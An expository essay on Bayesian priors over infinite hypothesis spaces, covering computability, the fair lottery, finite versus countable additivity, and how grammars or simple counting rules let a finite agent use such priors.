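# Can a finite agent have an infinitely complex prior?

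## What is a prior, and what could be infinite about it?

A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to competing hypotheses before seeing a piece of evidence. The idea comes from Bayesian epistemology, a theory of rational belief in which beliefs come in degrees that obey the laws of probability and change by a fixed rule when new evidence arrives. Many priors that statisticians and philosophers use cover infinitely many hypotheses, such as every possible bias of a coin, or every computer program that could have produced some string of data. This raises the question of whether a finite reasoner, such as a brain or a computer, can have a prior like that, or even one so complex that no finite description captures it. The answer depends on what it means for a prior to be "infinite" and for a reasoner to "have" it, and each word can mean several things.

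The number of hypotheses in a prior is a poor guide to how hard the prior is to compute, though the two are easily confused. Replying on the forum LessWrong to the question *What is an anti-Occamian prior*, Steven Byrnes described a prior that takes the N simplest hypotheses, where N is finite but extremely large, and gives more weight to the more complicated ones. He wanted to say that a larger N needs a bigger computer, so a brain cannot be using an enormous N. But he saw that this could not be strictly correct, because no computer of any size can compute the Solomonoff prior, which weights every program by 2 to the power of minus its length.

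### Bayes' rule in one example

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed. Exactly one of these possibilities is true, so together they form a hypothesis space, the set of alternatives over which a reasoner spreads probability. Someone who thinks two-headed coins are uncommon might assign a probability of 0.8 to "fair" and 0.2 to "two-headed", and these two probabilities are their prior.

Now the coin lands heads twice. A fair coin does this with probability 1/4 and a two-headed coin with probability 1. These are the likelihoods: the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

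P(H | x) = P(x | H) P(H) / [sum over all hypotheses of P(x | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ)]

For "fair" the product is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and for "two-headed" it is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Dividing each product by the total, 0.4, gives the posterior, which assigns probability 0.5 to each hypothesis. Averaging the hypotheses' forecasts with these new weights gives the predictive distribution for the next toss, in which heads has probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, up from 0.6 before any tosses.

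The total of 0.4 is the probability that the reasoner gave, at the outset, to seeing two heads. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) calls such a weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts the Bayes mixture. All of the reasoner's predictions follow from it. Three heads have a mixture probability of 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.3, so the probability of a third head after two is 0.3/0.4, which is again 0.75. A prior can therefore be written down either as weights on hypotheses or as a probability for every finite run of observations.

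### Countable and uncountable hypothesis spaces

A hypothesis space is countable if its members can be put in a numbered list, even one that never ends. For example, suppose a device shows heads on every toss except one, and hypothesis n is that the single tails comes on toss n. A prior can give hypothesis 1 the weight 1/2, hypothesis 2 the weight 1/4, hypothesis 3 the weight 1/8, and so on. The first ten hypotheses leave 1/1024 of the probability for all the others together. As the list continues, the remainder eventually drops below any positive number, so the weights sum to one. Adding up an endless list of weights relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities.

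Some hypothesis spaces are too large to list. If a coin's probability of heads, θ, can be any real number between 0 and 1, there are uncountably many hypotheses, and a smooth prior gives each single value probability zero. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore use a density, which assigns probability to ranges of values, and replace the sum in the mixture with an integral. With a flat density, the probability that θ lies between 0.5 and 0.75 is 0.25, and the probability that it is exactly 0.7 is zero. The predictions are still ordinary fractions. The probability that the first toss lands heads is 1/2, and the probability that the first two both do is 1/3, the integral of θ² from 0 to 1.

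### Computable numbers and computable priors

The standard account of what a finite procedure can do comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), which models a person calculating with pencil and paper. Turing's machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, and it looks at one square at a time. Its current condition and the symbol on that square determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. The tape never runs out, but the table of instructions is finite. Turing justified the limit on internal conditions by appealing to human memory. He argued that if a person had infinitely many states of mind, some would be arbitrarily close together and the person would confuse them.

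A real number is computable, on his definition, if such a machine can write out its digits. The number π qualifies although its decimal never ends, because a program can produce as many of its digits as anyone asks for. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, uses π to explain the modern version of the definition. Once a program has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and each further digit makes that range ten times narrower. In general, a real number is computable if a single program, given any whole number n, returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of it.

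Some numbers have no such program, and Turing described one. In a slightly simplified version, each machine's table of instructions translates into a whole number, so the machines form a list. Each machine on the list gets a 1 if it prints digits forever and a 0 if it at some point prints no more. These digits, placed after a binary point, define a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a machine could compute this number. A second machine could then use it to pick out the machines that print forever, and print the first digit of the first one's output, the second digit of the second one's, and so on. This second machine would also print forever, so it would be among the machines it picks out, say in place k. But to print its k-th digit it would first have to work out that same digit, so it would never print it. This is a contradiction, so no machine computes the number. Turing added that, for all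 he knew, any given number of digits might be calculable, only "not by a uniform process". This matters for approximation, because some fraction is close enough to his number for each level of accuracy, but no single program supplies the fraction for every level.

The definition of a computable prior also requires a single program. In *That Does Not Compute*, Belot considers priors over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, where a prior is fixed by the probabilities it gives to all finite strings. The prior is computable if one program, given any finite string and a number n, returns a fraction within 1/n of that string's probability. In one of Belot's examples, the prior treats the data as tosses of a coin with a known bias, and it is computable exactly when the bias is a computable number. In another, the prior is certain of one particular infinite sequence, and it is computable exactly when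 that sequence is. Every string then has probability 0 or 1, so each probability is easy to compute on its own. But a program that returned all of them correctly would reveal the sequence one symbol at a time, because at each step only one of the two possible continuations has probability 1. No such program can exist if the sequence is non-computable.

### Four things "infinite" can mean

With these definitions in hand, the phrase "an infinite prior" splits into at least four claims:

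- The prior covers infinitely many hypotheses. This is the sense that "infinite prior" will carry from here on.
- Some hypothesis contains an infinite object, such as a bias with an endless decimal expansion.
- No finite program computes the prior to any requested accuracy. Such a prior is infinitely complex.
- No fixed budget of time and memory is enough to use the prior.

An infinite object inside a hypothesis may be harmless if a short program can generate it, as with the endless decimal in "The bias is π/4". Arbitrary infinite objects are the problem. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild considers the standard statistical problem of estimating a probability distribution on the real line without assuming any particular shape. Each hypothesis is then a whole distribution, and specifying a prior over all of them generally requires infinitely many parameters. Statisticians choose a handful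 and use a ready-made construction to determine the rest. The resulting priors are usable, but Lopez-Wild doubts that they represent more than part of what the statistician believes.

A prior can have a short description and still be infeasible to use. Byrnes's backwards prior has a short description, since its N takes seven symbols to write in a notation for repeated exponentiation, but most of its weight falls on hypotheses so long that no physical memory could store one of them. Using a prior can also be infeasible in much smaller cases. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, mention a prior that spreads its weight evenly over all strings of n binary digits. The evidence is the output of a one-way function, which is easy to run forwards and, on the usual assumptions of cryptography, hard to reverse. The hypothesis space is finite and Bayes'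 rule applies, but drawing a sample from the posterior is infeasible once n is large.

For their main result, they construct two quantities whose joint distribution is computable, while the distribution of one given the exact value of the other is not, because it encodes the behaviour of every Turing machine. So no program can carry out the update, even though a program can compute the prior. The construction depends on observing a real number exactly, an event of probability zero, for which the ratio in Bayes' rule is undefined. When the evidence is a finite string with positive probability, as in the coin examples, the update is a ratio of two computable numbers and is therefore computable. The update is also computable when the measurement includes independent noise with a bounded, computable density, as it does in much of science.

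### Many hypotheses without complexity, and complexity without many hypotheses

Having infinitely many hypotheses and being infinitely complex are independent properties of a prior. The device with a single tails proves that a prior can have the first without the second. Its prior covers infinitely many hypotheses, but the rule "hypothesis n gets 2⁻ⁿ" fits on one line. A few lines of code could use this rule to compute the probability of any finite run. A run of k heads has probability 2⁻ᵏ, a run with its only tails at toss n has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and a run with two tails has probability zero.

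Conversely, a prior can be infinitely complex with only two hypotheses, both trivial to state. In the earlier example of a coin that is either fair or two-headed, let the weight w on "two-headed" be Turing's non-computable number. The probability of heads on the first toss is then w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/2, which equals (1 + w)/2. If a program could compute this probability to any requested accuracy, doubling its answer and subtracting one would give w to any requested accuracy, which is impossible because w is non-computable.

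All four combinations occur:

| | Finitely many hypotheses | Infinitely many hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Fair or two-headed, with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | One tails at toss n, with weight 2⁻ⁿ |
| Infinitely complex | Fair or two-headed, with weight w on two-headed | One tails at toss n, with weights that encode w |

The bottom right entry takes a little construction. Pair off the hypotheses, and let the n-th pair share a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Give two thirds of that share to the pair's first member if the n-th binary digit of w is 1, and to its second member if the digit is 0. Anyone who could compute the weights could read off the digits of w. (Belot reserves the word "prior" for assignments that give every finite string a positive probability, which the single-tails examples do not. Mixing them half and half with a fair coin satisfies him and leaves their computability as it was.)

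### Almost every prior is infinitely complex

By one way of counting, the prior with weight w is typical. A program is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all programs can be put in one numbered list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. Every computable prior has at least one program, and no program computes two priors, so there are only countably many computable priors.

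The set of all priors is uncountable. Even the two-hypothesis coin shows this, because it has a different prior for every weight between 0 and 1. Given any list of these weights, we can construct a new one whose n-th decimal digit is 4 if the n-th weight on the list has a 5 there, and 5 otherwise. The new weight differs from every weight on the list, so no list is complete. This argument does not prove that the computable numbers are uncountable. Turing explained that the new number would be computable only if a machine could generate the list of computable numbers, and that would require sorting the machines that print forever from those that stall, which no machine can do.

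The computable weights also have a total length of zero. For any ε > 0, we can cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on, so that the intervals together have length at most ε. A weight picked uniformly at random from between 0 and 1 is therefore non-computable with probability one. Allowing descriptions in ordinary mathematical prose instead of programs does not help. Turing's number has such a description, but any language has only countably many finite sentences, so almost all weights have no description in either form. An arbitrary prior over endless data is even harder to specify. Belot calls the task "infinitary twice over" because there are infinitely many strings, and the probability of each may need infinitely many digits.

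The count covers the priors that exist as mathematical objects, so it gives no reason to think that any reasoner has an infinitely complex one. Lopez-Wild observes that most of the probability measures statisticians and formal epistemologists use in practice are computable.

### Having a prior

Even the well-behaved prior with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on raises a difficulty for a bounded agent, a reasoner with finite memory, time and computing power at every moment. zulupineapple (2018) points out in *Against Occam's Razor* that only finitely many hypotheses could be written down in the lifetime of the universe. An agent that follows the halving rule will therefore consult only finitely many of its weights. Another agent might follow the same rule up to the trillionth hypothesis and a different one afterwards, and behave identically throughout its life. We can describe the prior by writing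 down the rule, compute it with a program that returns its values, or approximate it with a table of the first twenty weights, but this doesn't settle whose prior it is. That depends on what having a prior consists in, which philosophers disagree about. It might be dispositions to bet, for example, or something stored in the head. The question is which of the four kinds of infinity a finite agent's prior can have, and in what sense the agent has that prior.

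## What does an infinite list of hypotheses force a prior to look like?

A prior over an infinite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses has to give most of them very little probability. Eleven of them cannot each have a probability of 0.1 or more, because their total would be at least 1.1. In general, for any positive number e, at most 1/e hypotheses can have probability e or more. Every hypothesis after some point on the list must therefore have a probability below e. The probabilities may rise and fall along the list, but they must approach zero.

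The probability left for the rest of the list can shrink toward zero quickly or slowly. Under the halving rule, which assigns weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, 1/1024 is left after ten hypotheses. If hypothesis n gets 1/(n(n + 1)) instead, the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These also sum to one, but the first n of them leave 1/(n + 1), so it takes 1,023 hypotheses to reach 1/1024.

When a program can compute the weights and they sum to one, a program can also find where the negligible part of the list begins. For any small e > 0, it adds up the weights from the top until the total passes 1 − e, which leaves less than e for all the remaining hypotheses combined. A reasoner who needs a probability to within 0.001 can therefore work out which finitely many hypotheses to keep and ignore the rest.

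### Does the shrinking tail prove Occam's razor?

Occam's razor says that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence than complicated ones. In 2010, users of LessWrong debated an argument that derives the razor from the shrinking tail. It assumes that each hypothesis has a finite description, and that some measure of complexity, such as the description's length, puts only finitely many hypotheses at each level. If a hypothesis has a probability of 0.0001, at most 10,000 hypotheses, including that one, can be at least as likely. One of these has the highest level of complexity in the group, and every hypothesis above that level is less likely than the one we started with. So under any prior, sufficiently complex hypotheses are less likely than any given hypothesis with a positive probability.

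The argument works only if each level of complexity contains finitely many hypotheses. If we measured complexity by counting adjustable constants, infinitely many straight lines would share the same level, with two constants each, and their probabilities could shrink toward zero without any increase in complexity.

But the argument uses no other fact about complexity, and one critic exploited this by inventing a rival quantity, "flubbity". For hypotheses with a complexity below a million, flubbity is a million minus the complexity. From a million upwards, the two are equal. Each level of flubbity contains finitely many hypotheses, so the same proof shows that sufficiently flubby hypotheses are improbable. Yet among the hypotheses anyone is likely to write down, the less flubby one is always more complex. Preferring less flubby hypotheses therefore contradicts Occam's razor in nearly every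 practical case, even though the proof supports both equally well.

A defender can correctly reply that no two such measures disagree forever. Only finitely many hypotheses fall below any given level of complexity, so a list in order of flubbity eventually runs out of them, and everything later on the list is more complex. But this only constrains hypotheses far down the list. A scientist choosing between a straight line and a curve is comparing two hypotheses near the start, and the proof allows any ratio between their probabilities. It also allows complex hypotheses to hold most of the probability as a group. Suppose a prior gives 0.001 to one ten-bit hypothesis and spreads the other 0.999 evenly over the 2¹⁰⁰ hundred-bit hypotheses. Each long hypothesis is far less likely than the short one, but the truth is 999 times as likely to be among the long ones.

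### Priors that run backwards

Byrnes's backwards prior uses this freedom. With N = 4, the four simplest hypotheses get 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, in order of increasing complexity. The remaining 1/16 is divided among the rest of the list as 1/32, 1/64 and so on, so the probabilities only start to fall at the fifth hypothesis.

If we apply this to the single-tails device with N = 4, the reasoner gives tails a probability of 1/16 on the first toss. If heads keeps coming, this rises to 2/15 on the second toss, 4/13 on the third and 8/9 on the fourth. After four heads it drops to 1/2 and stays there until tails appears. For any N, the probability that the first k tosses are all heads is 1 − (2ᵏ − 1)/2ᴺ, for any k up to N. With N = 1,000, a reasoner who has seen 900 heads still gives tails a probability of less than 1/2⁹⁹ on the next toss.

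A larger N usually needs a larger computer, as Byrnes was inclined to think, but the memory needed grows slowly. Storing a typical N takes about log₂ N bits. Any number below 2ᵏ can be written with k binary digits, and few of these numbers have a much shorter description. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than k − 10 bits, so they can produce fewer than one in 1,024 of the numbers. Doubling N therefore adds only one bit, and 125 bytes are enough to store any N below 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

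Some enormous numbers, including Byrnes's N, take far less than that to specify. A tower of six 2s, in which each 2 is the exponent of the one below it, fits on one line. Written out in binary, the same number has more than 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ digits, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Whether anyone could use a prior with this N depends on the hypotheses. It is easy for the single-tails device, because for any run of heads a person could observe, the formula above gives a probability so close to 1 that "1" is accurate enough. But if the hypotheses are programs in order of length, half the weight falls on the N-th program, which is too long for any computer to write out. Even this prior favors simplicity more than it seems to, since "work out N, then build the N-th program and run it" is a short program that makes the same predictions as the N-th.

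We can remove that loophole by spreading the weight evenly over the first N programs, or by tilting it slightly towards the longer ones. Most of these programs have no description much shorter than themselves. A computer with m bits of memory can write out programs of at most m bits, and there are about 2ᵐ⁺¹ of those. Byrnes's idea does hold for a reasoner who has to write out typical hypotheses from such a prior, because memory then limits N. That limit grows exponentially with memory, however.

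### De Finetti's fair lottery

As N grows, the backwards prior gives less and less probability to any particular hypothesis. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti thought it should be possible for a prior to favour no hypothesis over any other. Bartha illustrates this idea with a lottery that has one ticket for every positive whole number, each equally likely to win. The tickets cannot all have the same positive probability p, because the probabilities of any more than 1/p tickets would add up to more than 1. So each ticket must have probability zero. By countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins would then be a sum of zeros, which is zero, although some ticket is certain to win.

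De Finetti's solution was to give up countable additivity and keep finite additivity, which requires probabilities to add up only for finitely many exclusive events. A probability that is finitely but not countably additive is called "merely finitely additive". The probabilities of individual tickets still tend to zero, but only trivially, since every ticket has probability zero. There is no point in the list after which the remaining tickets are negligible together, because the tickets after number m have a combined probability of 1 for every m.

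According to *Beyond Finite Additivity*, the strong law of large numbers, which concerns the long-run average of repeated trials, cannot be proved without countable additivity. There is also a betting argument against the lottery. Someone who values each ticket at zero would give any ticket away for nothing, and giving them all away guarantees losing the prize. No finite set of these deals guarantees a loss, so the argument depends on combining infinitely many bets. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, argues that a standard objection to such combinations is hasty because it conflates different senses in which a series of random payoffs can converge.

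The argument from accuracy is less clear. Kelley and Neth, in *Accuracy and Infinity*, penalize a set of credences by the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. They consider someone who gives credence 0 to each claim of the form "the winning number is at most N". If ticket 5 wins, the claims for N = 5, 6, 7 and so on are all true, and each adds 1 to the penalty, so the total is infinite. The same happens whichever ticket wins, while fully informed credences would have a penalty of 0.

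But countable additivity does not prevent this. In their second example, the credence that a number is at least N is 1/√(N + 1), which fits a countably additive prior with a slowly shrinking tail. If the number is 5, the false claims for N = 6, 7, 8 and so on add penalties of 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on, which also sum to infinity. DiBella's *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity* defends the lottery, arguing that it is no more problematic than a uniform distribution over a continuous range.

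### What the lottery predicts

Anyone who used the fair lottery as a prior for the single-tails device would make strange but very simple predictions, giving tails probability 0 on each toss and probability 1 of coming eventually. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, proves that finite additivity allows this combination. He also proves that a person with such a prior gives every event settled by finitely many tosses the same probability as someone who is certain that the device will show heads forever.

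*Countable Additivity and the Foundations of Bayesian Statistics* (Howard, 2006) models an observer who takes in a finite amount of information in a finite time. The possibilities form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, and Howard shows that any finitely additive probability on the tree's events is also countably additive.

To see why, consider an infinite list of exclusive events that together cover every possible sequence, where finitely many tosses would settle each event. Suppose arbitrarily long runs could leave it open which event has occurred. Each run has only two continuations, so at least one of them would also have arbitrarily long undecided extensions. By choosing such a continuation at every step, we could build an endless sequence that belongs to none of the events, which contradicts the assumption that they cover every sequence. So some fixed number of tosses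 settles which event has occurred. Only finitely many of the events can then be possible, and finite additivity is enough to add up their probabilities. The same reasoning works when the events cover only part of the tree, provided that finitely many tosses settle whether the sequence is in that part.

The fair lottery avoids this result because its list leaves out a hypothesis. The events "tails comes on toss 1", "tails comes on toss 2" and so on do not cover the sequence in which every toss lands heads. Adding "tails never comes" to the list and giving it all the probability produces a countably additive prior with the same predictions.

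*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) constructs a less extreme prior that is merely finitely additive and gives every finite run a positive probability. This prior also has a countably additive companion that agrees with it on every event that finite data can settle.

The lottery's probabilities are harder to determine for other events. The proportion of even numbers among the first n numbers approaches 1/2, so 1/2 is the natural probability that an even ticket wins. But the proportion of numbers whose first digit is 1 never converges. It is 1/9 among the numbers up to 999, about 5/9 up to 1,999, and 1/9 again up to 9,999.

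Vovk describes how to assign a value even here, using a free ultrafilter, which is a rule that classifies every set of whole numbers as "big" or "small". Exactly one of any set and its complement is big. Finite sets are small, any set that contains a big set is big, and the overlap of two big sets is big. Such a rule gives every sequence of proportions a "generalized limit". But its existence depends on the axiom of choice or a similarly nonconstructive assumption, so nobody can construct one.

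### Can a machine compute a fair lottery?

Lopez-Wild turns this difficulty into a general claim about finite agents, proving that no merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated algebra is computable. An algebra is a collection of events closed under "and", "or" and "not", and it is countably generated if we can build it from countably many events.

Most sets of whole numbers have no finite description, so a machine that takes any set as input must read an endless list of facts about the set. It must print its first approximation after reading only finitely many of them. Suppose the set contains every whole number and the list runs "1 is in, 2 is in, 3 is in" and so on. The fair lottery gives this set probability 1, so at some point the machine must print a fraction within 1/4 of 1. Say it has read m facts by then. Another list could start with the same m facts and continue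 "m + 1 is out, m + 2 is out" forever. That list describes a finite set, which has probability 0, so the machine is wrong when it prints the same fraction.

The halving prior has no such problem. Once the machine has checked which of the first ten numbers are in the set, it can compute the set's probability to within 1/1024, because the rest of the list can add at most that much. This bound shrinks as the machine checks more numbers, so it can reach any desired precision after finitely many checks.

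Lopez-Wild's general proof relies on continuity. Every computable function is continuous, which roughly means that codes that share a long enough beginning lead to nearly the same answer. Countable additivity is also a kind of continuity, because when a growing sequence of sets has union A, their probabilities approach the probability of A. A probability that is only finitely additive lacks this second kind of continuity. Lopez-Wild infers that it is discontinuous and therefore not computable.

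That inference depends on which facts the codes contain, and it has a gap. Besides facts about single numbers, Lopez-Wild's codes list every finite or cofinite set that lies inside the event or contains it. A cofinite set leaves out only finitely many numbers. Lopez-Wild argues in a footnote that if a set U lies inside the union of a growing sequence of sets, it must lie inside one of them. This is true when U is finite, but it can fail when U is cofinite. For example, {2, 3, 4, …} lies inside the set of all whole numbers, which is the union of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, but not inside any one of these sets.

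A complete code for a cofinite event eventually lists a cofinite set inside the event, which no code for a finite event can do. If every event is finite or cofinite, a machine can therefore compute the fair lottery's probabilities. It reads the code until a finite set containing the event is listed, and prints 0, or until a cofinite set inside the event is listed, and prints 1. These events form a countably generated algebra, so the fair lottery on them is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The computation is even easier with a finite code that marks the event as finite or cofinite and lists the exceptions.

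The theorem's conclusion does hold for Lopez-Wild's own example, the lottery on all sets of whole numbers. The set of even numbers is neither finite nor cofinite, but every finite part of its code also fits some finite set, which has probability 0, and some cofinite set, which has probability 1. The fraction the machine prints after reading that part would therefore have to be close to both 0 and 1.

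Finite codes do not always help, either. Suppose the machine receives a program that decides which numbers are in the event, and must return the lottery's probability for that event to within 1/4. We can write a program that runs the machine on the program's own code and outputs "in" for each number until the machine returns an estimate. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, the program outputs "out" from then on, so its set is finite and has probability 0. If the estimate is below 1/2, or the machine never returns one, the program outputs "in" forever, and its set has probability 1. The machine therefore either misses the true probability by at least 1/2 or returns no estimate.

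| How the agent receives an event | Halving prior | Fair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A finite code that marks the set as finite or cofinite and lists the exceptions | Computable | Computable |
| A program that decides which numbers are in the set | Computable | Not computable |
| An endless list of which numbers are in and which are out | Computable | Not computable |

### Must a bounded agent be countably additive?

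Lopez-Wild concludes that if a bounded agent's credences are coherent, they must be countably additive. Lopez-Wild intends this as a claim about what such agents can do, and then uses it to argue about what rationality can require of them, which is a separate dispute. The claim about what they can do needs qualifying. The finite and cofinite sets in the counterexample are important because, for the single-tails device, they are exactly the sets of hypotheses that a fixed number of tosses can confirm or rule out.

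People also usually receive events as sentences, such as "the winning number is over a million", rather than as endless lists of numbers. Someone could assign probability 1 to that sentence, 0 to "the winning number is at most a million", 1/2 to "the winning number is even" and 1/10 to "the winning number ends in 7". One short rule gives all these probabilities. If a set follows a repeating pattern from some point on, its probability is the fraction of numbers in one repetition that belong to the set. These probabilities are computable, and they are finitely but not countably additive.

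The rule gives no answer for the numbers whose first digit is 1, and no program could extend it correctly to every set that a program can define. A bounded agent can therefore have a prior that is finitely but not countably additive over a limited range of events, but it cannot compute a fair lottery over every event it could describe with a program. Even within the limited range, this agent and someone who expects heads forever disagree about whether tails will ever come, but both give probability zero to tails coming by any given toss, so no finite run of tosses could favour the agent's prior over the other.

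## How can a finite agent describe and exactly use an infinite prior?

A finite agent can use an infinite prior without listing its hypotheses if it has a rule that gives the probability of every finite run of data. The agent only receives finite runs, and it can predict what comes next by dividing the probability of a longer run by that of the shorter run it extends. If the rule is short and the arithmetic is quick, the agent can do this however many hypotheses the prior contains. Several standard priors work this way, including some in which each hypothesis contains infinitely many numbers.

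### From finite strings to infinite sequences

Suppose the data are 0s and 1s. To be consistent, a rule that assigns probabilities to finite strings must give the empty string probability 1, and the probability of any string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, so that P(01) = P(010) + P(011). A rule that assigns probabilities to the next symbol guarantees this. For example, if the first symbol is 1 with probability 1/2, and another 1 follows it with probability 2/3, then 11 has probability 1/3 and 10 has probability 1/6, which add up to 1/2, the probability of the string 1.

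By the Kolmogorov extension theorem, a consistent rule for the probabilities of finite strings also fixes the probabilities of events about infinite sequences, if probabilities are countably additive. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) builds these probabilities in stages. The event that a sequence begins with a certain string gets that string's probability. An event that depends only on the first n symbols gets the total probability of the length-n strings that make it true. Carathéodory's theorem then extends these probabilities to every event that we can build from such events by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. The probability of any of these events is the lowest total we can approach by listing strings so that every sequence in the event begins with one of them, and adding up their probabilities.

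Carathéodory's theorem only applies if the probabilities from the first stage are already countably additive. Chin (2019), in *New simple proofs of the Kolmogorov extension theorem and Prokhorov's theorem*, observes that probabilities on binary sequences meet this condition automatically. As in Howard's tree argument, only finitely many of the exclusive events can be possible, so ordinary addition is enough.

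An agent's rule for finite strings therefore also determines its probabilities for events in the infinite future. The probability that a coin lands heads forever is the limit of the probabilities of k heads in a row as k grows. The rule also determines the probability that the proportion of heads converges to a value between 0.5 and 0.75. The theorem does not assign a probability to every set of sequences. Du and colleagues note that, on standard assumptions of set theory, no countably additive probability can do this if it gives each single sequence probability zero. The theorem also depends on countable additivity, which the fair lottery lacks. This is why the lottery could agree with certainty of endless heads on the probability of every finite string.

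Even when the rule fixes a probability, the agent may be unable to compute it. Suppose a device picks program n with probability 2⁻ⁿ and runs it one step per toss, showing heads until the program stops and tails from then on. The agent can compute the probability of any finite run of tosses to any accuracy by running enough of the programs for that many steps and ignoring the rest. But it can't compute the probability that tails ever comes, which is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all the programs that eventually stop. The binary digits of that sum would show which programs stop, so it is non-computable for much the same reason as Turing's number.

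### Grammars and random generators

If the hypotheses are formulas or programs, an agent can describe a prior over them by describing a random process that writes them. *Calibrating Generative Models* (Icard, 2019) studies grammars, which are sets of rules for rewriting symbols, where each rule has a probability. One example starts with the symbol X and replaces it with "a" or "aX", each with probability 1/2, until no X remains. To write "aaa", the process must choose "aX" twice and then "a", which has probability 1/8. A string of k a's has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so if that string stands for hypothesis k, these two rules produce the halving prior over an infinite list.

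A derivation's probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, and a string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its derivations. The rule probabilities can depend on what the process has written so far, as they do in *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026). At every step, the probabilities of the available rules must sum to one.

The weights of the finished hypotheses can still sum to less than one, because the process might never finish. Chi and Geman's *Estimation of Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* gives an example in which A becomes AA with probability p and "a" with probability 1 − p. Let s be the probability that the process finishes. It can finish at once, or it can produce two copies of A that both have to finish, so s = (1 − p) + ps². The correct value of s is the smaller of the two solutions, 1 and (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.6,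 derivations that finish within one round have total probability 0.4, those that finish within two have 0.496, and the total approaches 2/3 with further rounds. The remaining 1/3 is the probability that the derivation goes on forever. The weights sum to one only if p is at most 1/2.

A process can also run forever even if it has some chance of stopping at every step. If it stops at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), starting from t = 1, the probability that it is still running after n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. It stops at exactly step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), so this generator produces the slowly shrinking prior from the previous section. But if the chance of stopping at step t is 1/(eᵗ + 1), starting from t = 0, that chance shrinks so fast that the process has only about a 0.702 probability of ever stopping, as Du and colleagues find.

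An agent can check for this problem with some kinds of grammar but not others. For context-free grammars, in which each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of its neighbors, Stüber (2012) gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the grammar's size. For unrestricted grammars, Icard notes that no algorithm can decide whether the process finishes with probability one. So an agent could have a complete description of a random generator and still be unable to tell whether the generator's weights sum to one.

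Icard also shows that the grammars that finish with probability one define exactly the computable probability distributions over finite strings. So every computable prior over a list of hypotheses has a random generator. The agent can also use this generator to update on evidence that rules hypotheses out, if a program can check which ones survive. It runs the generator repeatedly and discards any hypothesis that conflicts with the evidence. This is slow when the evidence is surprising. If the surviving hypotheses had a combined prior probability of 1/1,000, the agent needs 1,000 runs on average to obtain one of them.

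In *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling*, Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2019) use a grammar as a prior over formulas that explain time series. The grammar has five basic patterns, such as a linear trend or a repeating cycle. With probability 0.3 it combines two smaller formulas, and otherwise it picks a basic pattern. Since 0.3 is below 1/2, this process ends with probability one, and the average formula contains 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 randomly chosen patterns. They applied the grammar to airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960 and drew 60 formulas approximately from the posterior, of which about 97% contained a cycle or an abrupt change. Their prior has a short, exact description, but they can only approximate its posterior by sampling, because exact calculation requires more structure than a grammar provides.

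### A coin of unknown bias

A coin whose bias θ could be any number between 0 and 1 has this structure. Suppose θ has a uniform prior and the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. To find the probability that the next toss is heads, we need the probability of the observed tosses and the probability of those tosses followed by heads, each averaged over all possible biases.

We can find this average without calculus. We choose a point at random on a line from 0 to 1 and call its position θ. For each toss, we choose another random point and count it as heads if it falls to the left of θ. This happens with probability θ, so the points behave like tosses of a coin with that bias. After n tosses there are n + 1 random points, and θ is equally likely to be the leftmost, the second from the left, and so on. The number of heads is the number of points to the left of θ, so it is equally likely to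 be any number from 0 to n, with probability 1/(n + 1) each.

All orders with the same number of heads are equally likely. There are 120 ways to arrange 7 heads in 10 tosses, so each has probability 1/(11 × 120) = 1/1320. If the next toss is also heads, there are 8 heads in 11 tosses. There are 165 ways to arrange these, so each has probability 1/(12 × 165) = 1/1980. The probability of heads on the next toss is the ratio of the two:

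(1/1980) / (1/1320) = 1320/1980 = 8/12

The same calculation for h heads in n tosses gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The agent needs only two counters, one for heads and one for tails, even though the prior covers uncountably many biases. The counters also determine the posterior for θ. After 7 heads and 3 tails, its density is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³, and integrating the density from 0.5 to 1 gives a probability of 0.887 that the coin favors heads.

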